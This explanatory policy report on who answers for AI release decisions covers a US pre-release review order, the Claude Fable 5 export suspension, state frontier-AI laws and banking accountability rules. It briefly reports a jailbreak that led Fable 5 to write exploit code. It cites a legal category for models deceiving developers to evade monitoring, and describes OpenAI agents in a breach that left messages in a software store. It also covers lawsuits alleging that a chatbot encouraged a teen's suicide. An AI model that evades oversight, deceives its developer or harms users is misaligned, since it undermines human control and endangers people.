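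An outsider can easily trace that decision to a person, because there is only one director at a time. But the director helps set the threshold and also judges whether a model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch an error.

Participation is voluntary. The order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing models, and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company could not rely on it to challenge a review that took too long.

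### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government already had a team that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the order, the three agencies only have to consult NIST, and the text does not mention CAISI.

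CAISI was also poorly placed to help. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June post by a former White House staff member, reports that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement and could not communicate with other agencies. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, so the author may have ties to a company the policy affects.

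According to De Mooy, the administration also reportedly told CAISI, days after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### A framework that companies could not copy

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish it, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the White House would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

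Officials showed the final framework to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Unnamed sources described some of the contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The classified threshold may be more precise, but companies that haven't seen it can't use it to plan a release.

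The same sources said various officials, rather than a single office, would review each model. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access to it. These logs would help investigators trace a leak to a person. The sources did not describe a similar record of who asked a company to wait, or why.

A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before a model's release. The review would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach too, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model behind most of the agents.

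By 13 October the White House still had not published the framework, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model. This kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times (2026), covered any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, which included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

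Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), which is why some accounts say the suspension lasted 18 days and others 19. On 26 June, Lutnick had already exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5.

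#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that answering a question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

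Commerce's best argument may be that a foreign company could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without getting the model itself. The company would use distillation, which means training its own model on a very large number of Fable 5's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

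#### Who judged the danger

The letter came after Amazon researchers found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them, TechCentral reported. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, and in its statement of 12 June it disagreed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

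Lutnick approved the order, but it is harder to find out who assessed the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled that work and cited CAISI. Cybersecurity News (2026) instead attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers.

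Both could be right, since Amazon and the NSA may have raised the concerns and CAISI may have assessed them. But if CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of this period, it matters who did the assessment and when. In the reported answer, Kessler named an office but no individual.

Few people had the formal power to stop the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need their sign-off and that this one had no interagency review.

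#### Getting the order lifted

The licence requirement applied "until further notice". On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to rescind it and "who in the administration decides" whether to restore access. They also asked which officials, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

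Lutnick announced the end of the controls. He cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found. This broadly explains why he changed his mind, but another developer couldn't use it to work out how strong its own safeguards must be. Anthropic said the negotiations had no rules, protocol or playbook.

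Under the letter, Anthropic could still apply for a licence. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. Kessler held that post, so he would have been reviewing an order signed by his superior. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Now that Lutnick has withdrawn the controls, the court may never rule on that question.

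### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements, neither of which includes the name of the official who made the request.

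OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework, which did not yet exist. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government vetted the partners. De Mooy says about 100 organisations were approved and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

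| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Export control letter | None cited, only a request |
| Official who signed or announced it | Howard Lutnick | No name published |
| Stated reason | Risk of military-intelligence use abroad | No specific finding published |
| Criteria for lifting it | None published | None published |
| Route of appeal | Licence application, administrative appeal or lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal against |
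| Who ended it | Howard Lutnick | "The Trump administration" |

The harsher measure, set out in Lutnick's letter, was also better documented. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter, members of Congress questioned Kessler about it, and a customer had a government decision to challenge in court. OpenAI's customers had only Altman's statement that a request existed.

Altman could argue that he had little choice, since Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. Under Thompson's account of compulsion, that would reduce his responsibility for the delay but not remove it, because OpenAI could still have refused or asked for the request in writing. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order. Because of that threat, an official can delay a release without signing anything.

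### Why keep the rules secret?

The government has a good reason to classify the tests. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that publishing them could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests it had seen. MLCommons hid its official prompts for the opposite reason, that developers could train models to do well on them.

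One argument for leaving the threshold flexible is that officials who publish a number may end up defending it after it has stopped measuring the danger, as in the earlier example of a threshold of 20 hacking tasks. Hyperdimensional doubted that a safety standard written in June would still be relevant by September.

None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. An adversary would learn little about software flaws from knowing when the 30 days begin or which official can extend them. Companies have good reason to protect their unreleased models, but the government could publish the confidentiality rules without revealing anything about a particular model.

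De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but objects that without published thresholds, deadlines and written reasons, nobody can tell a proper review from a political favour. She would set a maximum review period, after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its basis. A developer could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

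Automatic release is the riskiest part of her proposal, since understaffed reviewers could run out of time on a dangerous model. But someone would have to sign an order to stop a release, which would create the kind of record that was missing for GPT-5.6.

Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could show favouritism, for example by secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the current rules an outsider might not find out if it did.

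### What export controls publish

US export controls offer a middle way between full secrecy and full disclosure. For decades, the government has published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company can measure its product against the published figure to find out whether it needs a licence.

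AI has no equally convenient measure of danger. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, and an earlier federal threshold was set at 10²⁶ operations. But developers can make a model much more capable with a little extra training that barely changes the total. De Mooy therefore treats a computing threshold as a way for companies to know when to expect a review, whose result depends on tests of dangerous abilities. The NSA could publish the threshold and keep the tests classified.

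By this standard, the critics are right about thresholds, because a developer can't now predict whether the government will consider its model covered. But export control practice is less open than the comparison suggests, because the letter to Anthropic was an export control measure, and is-informed letters are confidential by design. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

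Commerce could have chosen a more public route. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could list those features in a temporary export control category that applies to every developer. Kessler, speaking about regulation in general, told the committee that he didn't think more of it "equates to more national security".

### Who should have the power to block a model?

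After the Fable 5 suspension, several AI executives called for a more predictable system, but they disagreed about who should run it. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by AI developers and backed by the US government. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, according to TechCentral.

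Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being offered in the US market. Most of the body's board members would be independent technical experts, and the rest would represent industry, government and the open-source community. The board would answer to the government. The tests would be published, so a developer refused permission could dispute them.

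One concern is that developers would pay the people who judge their models. A compulsory fee would reduce that problem, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after a bad result. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecommunications regulator, also argues that voluntary compliance produces "a suggestion, not a standard". The body would not replace export controls, so a future commerce secretary could still overrule it by letter.

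Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Its head would be a public official whom Congress could call to testify, and a company could presumably challenge a refusal in court. This arrangement would make decisions easiest to trace, provided the law required the agency to give written reasons. It would also concentrate power in the federal government, which worries the Center for American Progress. The group wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

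Either plan would need support in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

Members of Congress have proposed several narrower measures:

- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, which would make developers answer to auditors.
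- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Commerce could then no longer keep such a report to itself.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items that already fall under export rules. It would strengthen the legal basis for orders like Lutnick's and leave Commerce in charge.

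The Center for American Progress also describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of the gaps it identifies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

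Outsiders can learn some names from a board committee, as they already could from OpenAI's, because companies normally disclose their directors. An auditor may find problems that part-time directors would miss, but someone then has to act on the findings. Under Meta's proposed settlement with the states, the auditor would have the right to speak to the states' attorneys general, who can go to court. Nobody could sue a company for breaking the accord if it ignored its auditor.

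Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Congress and journalists now have a named official to question. But Executive Order 14409 gives Clayton's office no specific part in reviewing models, and it leaves the NSA's director, who works within the Defense Department, to decide which models are covered. It is unclear whether Clayton could overrule that director, or whether a company contesting a delay should go to Clayton, the NSA or Lutnick.

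## Laws that require a named person and laws that stop at the company

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of these laws makes a company say who approved a release. California's legislature came closer to requiring that in 2024 with its bill SB 1047.

### The signature in SB 1047

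In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer", and to designate senior personnel to make sure staff followed the company's safety protocol. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, not by how people would use them.

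The Attorney General would have learned more from the signed statement than from a signed EU declaration of conformity. The statement had to describe "the process used by the signing officer to verify compliance", including the materials the officer had reviewed and any tests that supported the statement. It also had to include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not prevent serious harm. An officer who had reviewed no materials would have had to disclose that or lie about it.

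The signed statement required by the bill would have been due within 30 days after a model's first release, so it would not have served as approval for that release. OpenAI would presumably have had until 3 October 2026 to send one for GPT-6 Astra, which customers began using a month earlier. The signatory might have had no say in the release, but the Attorney General would have had a senior officer to question about it. The public might also have been able to request the statement, since the bill's official summary mentions exemptions from public records law only for the safety protocol and the audit report.

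Earlier versions put the signing officer at greater personal risk. LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, has an early text that required a signed certificate and expanded the crime of perjury to cover it, and a later one that used the words "under penalty of perjury". In California, perjury can lead to four years in prison. It requires a person to state something they know is false, so some people in the industry exaggerated the risk when they feared that founders could be jailed because a model had behaved unexpectedly. An officer certifying a poorly understood technology might still have worried about how a prosecutor would read the certificate after a disaster.

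The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause in August 2024. Calvin, writing for a group that backed the bill, said in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it now imposed "no new criminal liability". Fortune (2024) reported that a civil penalty for lying to the government had replaced the criminal one. But the final text set no penalty for the signing officer, and its main civil penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply, so an officer who knowingly lied might have faced prosecution anyway.

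### SB 53 holds the company to its own framework

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company can meet both requirements by describing a committee. OpenAI's framework for this law makes a company responsible for compliance.

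Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report has to include a way for "a natural person" to contact the developer, but that phrase refers to someone outside the company. Nobody at the company has to sign the report or be named in it.

The company also pays the penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", does not file a required report, or makes a materially false statement about its risks. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or more than $10 million for a model that cost over $100 million.

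A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to say who proposed or approved the change. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

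#### Incident reports

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report covers the date, what happened, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but the law does not require the report to name who was in charge.

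Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* takes these reports through a confidential channel, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The law defines an incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach may not qualify. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".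 OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. But whether they deceived OpenAI by leaving messages in its software store is debatable, and a company that decided they hadn't could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

#### The law after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. In November 2026, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and that it needed to ensure it received enough information on serious incidents.

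The report lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, and the disclosure lets readers take them into account, which readers of a European standard from JTC 21 usually can't do.

California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53 yet. Its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on other laws. Those laws probably suit its aims better, because the state wants court orders and SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

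### Employees who report a danger

The whistleblower rules are probably the part of SB 53 most likely to lead an investigator to a person. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

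Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower every month and share the reports, with the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it, but the others would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about it. SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping these reports, whereas SB 1047 would have required companies to keep them for seven years.

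The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring may have had this protection, if they wrote after the law took effect in January 2026. It would also depend on whether they worked on these risks, whether the executives had authority over them and how serious they reasonably believed the danger was. SB 53 would not have protected what they told the New York Times, because journalists are not on its list of recipients. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have covered employees in any job, as well as corporate officers and contractors working on these risks.

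### New York drops its senior personnel

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators would make the following year. The version she signed required large developers to "Designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", as National Law Review summarised it. Hochul signed the amendment, which replaced the whole text, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

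The replacement text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the duty to designate senior personnel. A large developer must instead file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement includes "the name and contact information of a point of contact", and a second and third contact. The contacts receive inquiries from government, and a company could choose three lawyers who have never seen a test result. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact information.

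The statement must cover owners in much more detail. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. New York will therefore know who owns a developer, but not necessarily who approves its models.

New York probably made the change in part to match California's law. CalMatters (2025) cited a report that the rewrite was "largely to align with California's language", and California's SB 53 does not require companies to designate anyone. Consistent rules are cheaper for companies to follow, but New York gave up the stricter requirement.

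The developer also pays any penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, and a developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

New York could still require a responsible officer through regulation, because the new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The department it belongs to already makes the banks and insurers it supervises file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their chief information security officer.

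### Auditors who have to sign

Illinois passed an AI safety law in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit of large developers. From January 2027, developers must give the state points of contact, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

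The most useful clause for tracing decisions specifies what the auditor must examine. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required the audit report to cover how the developer polices its own compliance, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The report also had to list the people involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. The enacted law keeps the assessment of senior personnel and the list of audit staff, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

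An auditor judging "empowerment" has to ask whether the head of safety can refuse a release or can only recommend against it, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the earlier text did not separately require a developer to designate anyone, so a company with no responsible officer might get a critical report without having broken the law.

Developers must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the earlier text, they could redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Those grounds would rarely cover an auditor's name. The public may therefore learn who audited a company's safety work but not who ran that work.

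In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on who is fit to check AI models. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says they will need expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported. Both laws should help a customer judge whether an auditor is qualified, but someone at the developer still has to decide what to do about a bad result.

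Independence is also hard to define. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, reports that the METR investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Free access leaves investigators dependent on the company they are investigating, but a rule against it would have made this investigation much more expensive.

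### Britain's nominated individual

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a named person at legal risk, though it covers self-driving vehicles, not general AI models. A company that wants the government to authorise its self-driving system must provide information about safety and nominate an individual to be responsible for that information. If the company withholds safety-relevant information, or gives safety-relevant information that is false or misleading, it commits an offence and the nominated individual may be guilty too.

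The individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. This gives them a reason to question engineers and check test results before anything goes to the regulator, and to keep a record of it. The penalties include imprisonment, with a longer maximum sentence for cases involving death or serious injury.

If a company nominates someone without access to the evidence, that person could be liable but poorly informed, like the compliance director in the loosened-filter example. The due diligence defence reduces this unfairness, since a nominee who made serious inquiries and was deceived by colleagues should escape conviction.

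The offence concerns what a company reports, so a company that honestly reports a danger does not commit it. This makes sense in Britain because the government can then refuse to authorise the vehicle. In California, a nominated individual could report a danger to the Attorney General just as honestly, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to block the release. If California copied the offence without creating that power, it would get better information but might not be able to act on it in time.

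No one has had to test the defence. The government's timetable puts the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

### A name on file in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Later rules extended this to services that generate text, images and other content. A company must file within ten working days of launching the service, giving the Cyberspace Administration of China its name, the type of algorithm, how it uses the algorithm and a report assessing its own risks. In the online filing system, the company also enters the details of a person responsible for algorithm security.

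The regulator publishes lists of algorithms with the company, product, filing number and a short description of how each algorithm works, but not the name of the person responsible. Officials therefore know whom to contact, while a user harmed by an algorithm has only the company's name, as in the United States.

The filing rules do not make the responsible person personally liable. The penalties for breaking the main duties are warnings, orders to correct the problem, suspension of updates and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and they all apply to the company. Most reported enforcement has been orders to correct or withdraw services. It is not publicly known how often officials question the responsible person, or whether that person can usually stop a launch.

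Other Chinese laws do allow fines for individuals. In 2022 the same regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. It also fined Didi's chairman, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, and announced both names. They were the two most senior people at the company, and the regulator could have identified them without any filing.

| Law | Who must be identified | Who receives the name | What that person risks |
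|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | A senior officer who signs | Attorney General | No penalty in the bill, but existing law on false documents |
| SB 53, California | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, New York | Three contacts | State office | No personal penalty |
| SB 315, Illinois | Points of contact, and the auditors | State agency for the contacts, the public for the auditors | Penalties described fall on the developer |
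| Automated Vehicles Act, Britain | Nominated individual | The regulator | Conviction, unless they exercised due diligence |
| Algorithm filing rules, China | Person responsible for algorithm security | The regulator | No personal penalty in the filing rules |

### Suing the person who set the date

Under general principles of American law, someone harmed by a product can sue the company and any executive who directed or took part in a wrongful act, even if no law requires the company to designate a responsible person. A senior post alone does not make an executive liable, so the plaintiff has to link the executive to a particular decision.

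Matthew and Maria Raine tried to do this in August 2025, when they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In their complaint against Altman, the Raines allege that he moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event, which squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. They also sued up to ten unnamed employees who they say helped decide to cut the testing short. If the case continues, the Raines can demand the documents that would identify these employees and show who objected.

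Even if the Raines prove that Altman moved the date, they must still connect the shorter tests to Adam's death. A few more weeks of testing might not have revealed how the model behaved in very long conversations, and even if it had, OpenAI might have released the model anyway. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly helps an investigator ask who shortened the tests, but a wrongful death claim requires proof of every step from that decision to the death.

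In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. This defence is mainly about how he used the product and would not establish who had chosen the launch date. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025, so no jury had considered the allegations about Altman.

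In an earlier lawsuit, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked before starting the company. She argued that they had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children without adequate protection or warnings.

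Character Technologies replied that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's answers as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and said she was not prepared to treat the answers as speech at that stage. The founders separately argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. A court can accept that argument without considering what they decided or knew.

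In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, together with families who had brought similar cases in other states. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but no court will decide in her case whether Shazeer and De Freitas were personally responsible for releasing the product to children.

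## Making individual managers answerable: a bank, an aircraft and a design for AI developers

The families in these lawsuits had to work out, after a death, who had made the decision that mattered. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required every British bank to tell its regulators in advance which executive is responsible for each part of the business. If something goes wrong in one part, the regulators know whom to question, and they can fine or ban that person.

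Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, much as Thompson's officials did.

### Approval, statement, map and reasonable steps

A bank that wants to appoint a chief information officer must check that the candidate is fit for the post and then apply to a regulator, which can refuse. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, makes sure that banks are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and markets. The FCA decided 99.7% of applications within the three-month deadline (FCA, 2026).

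The bank sends a statement of responsibilities with the application, setting out what this person will answer for. It also keeps a responsibilities map, which lists all the senior managers' duties together and shows who reports to whom. The map can reveal a duty that nobody holds. In the earlier example of the outdated hacking threshold, a map that listed "review the threshold" would have shown no manager's name beside it.

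Once appointed, the manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank follows the rules. If the bank breaks a rule, the manager is at fault only if the regulator shows that they did less than it could reasonably expect of someone in that position. Parliament first passed a stricter version that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but repealed it before it took effect.

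### TSB moves its customers to a new system

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new system that Sabadell's technology companies, known together as SABIS, would build and run. The main move happened over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not log in or make payments. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

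The Prudential Regulation Authority's earlier *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank itself lets readers follow the decision to go live almost day by day.

| Date in April 2018 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Give Lloyds notice, which ended TSB's fallback option | Board |
| 18 | Consider the recommendation to go ahead and create a sub-committee that could authorise it | Board |
| 19 | Authorise the executives to start | Board sub-committee |
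| 20 | Start the move | A team of executives |
| 22 | Authorise the executives to finish and go live | Board sub-committee |

TSB's executives made the recommendation in a 972-page memo, which included an attestation from each member of the executive committee that their department was ready. None of these attestations was complete on 10 April, when the board gave up the fallback. Eight were complete when the board met on 18 April, and it expected the other four later that day.

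The attestations were supposed to be the executives' own judgements, but all except Abarca's had the same wording. His had an extra paragraph, which said that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The confirmation was a letter of 5 April in which SABIS expressed confidence about tests it had not finished. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter, and the board's papers did not include the original. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB.

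TSB also had three lines of defence, in which departments manage their own risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors check both. About two weeks before the move, the executive committee asked the risk team to wind up its work to avoid distracting people from preparing. In an opinion of 17 April, the risk team still supported going ahead, but noted that it had only limited coverage of some of the testing.

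TSB (2019) defended the board by saying it had relied on the attestations, assurances from suppliers, nine successful rehearsals and earlier transfers, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but had not put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives. According to QA Financial, the new system went live with more than 2,000 testing defects, and the board had heard about roughly 800 of them. The board disagreed with parts of the review and said the information it had at the time did not point to disruption on this scale.

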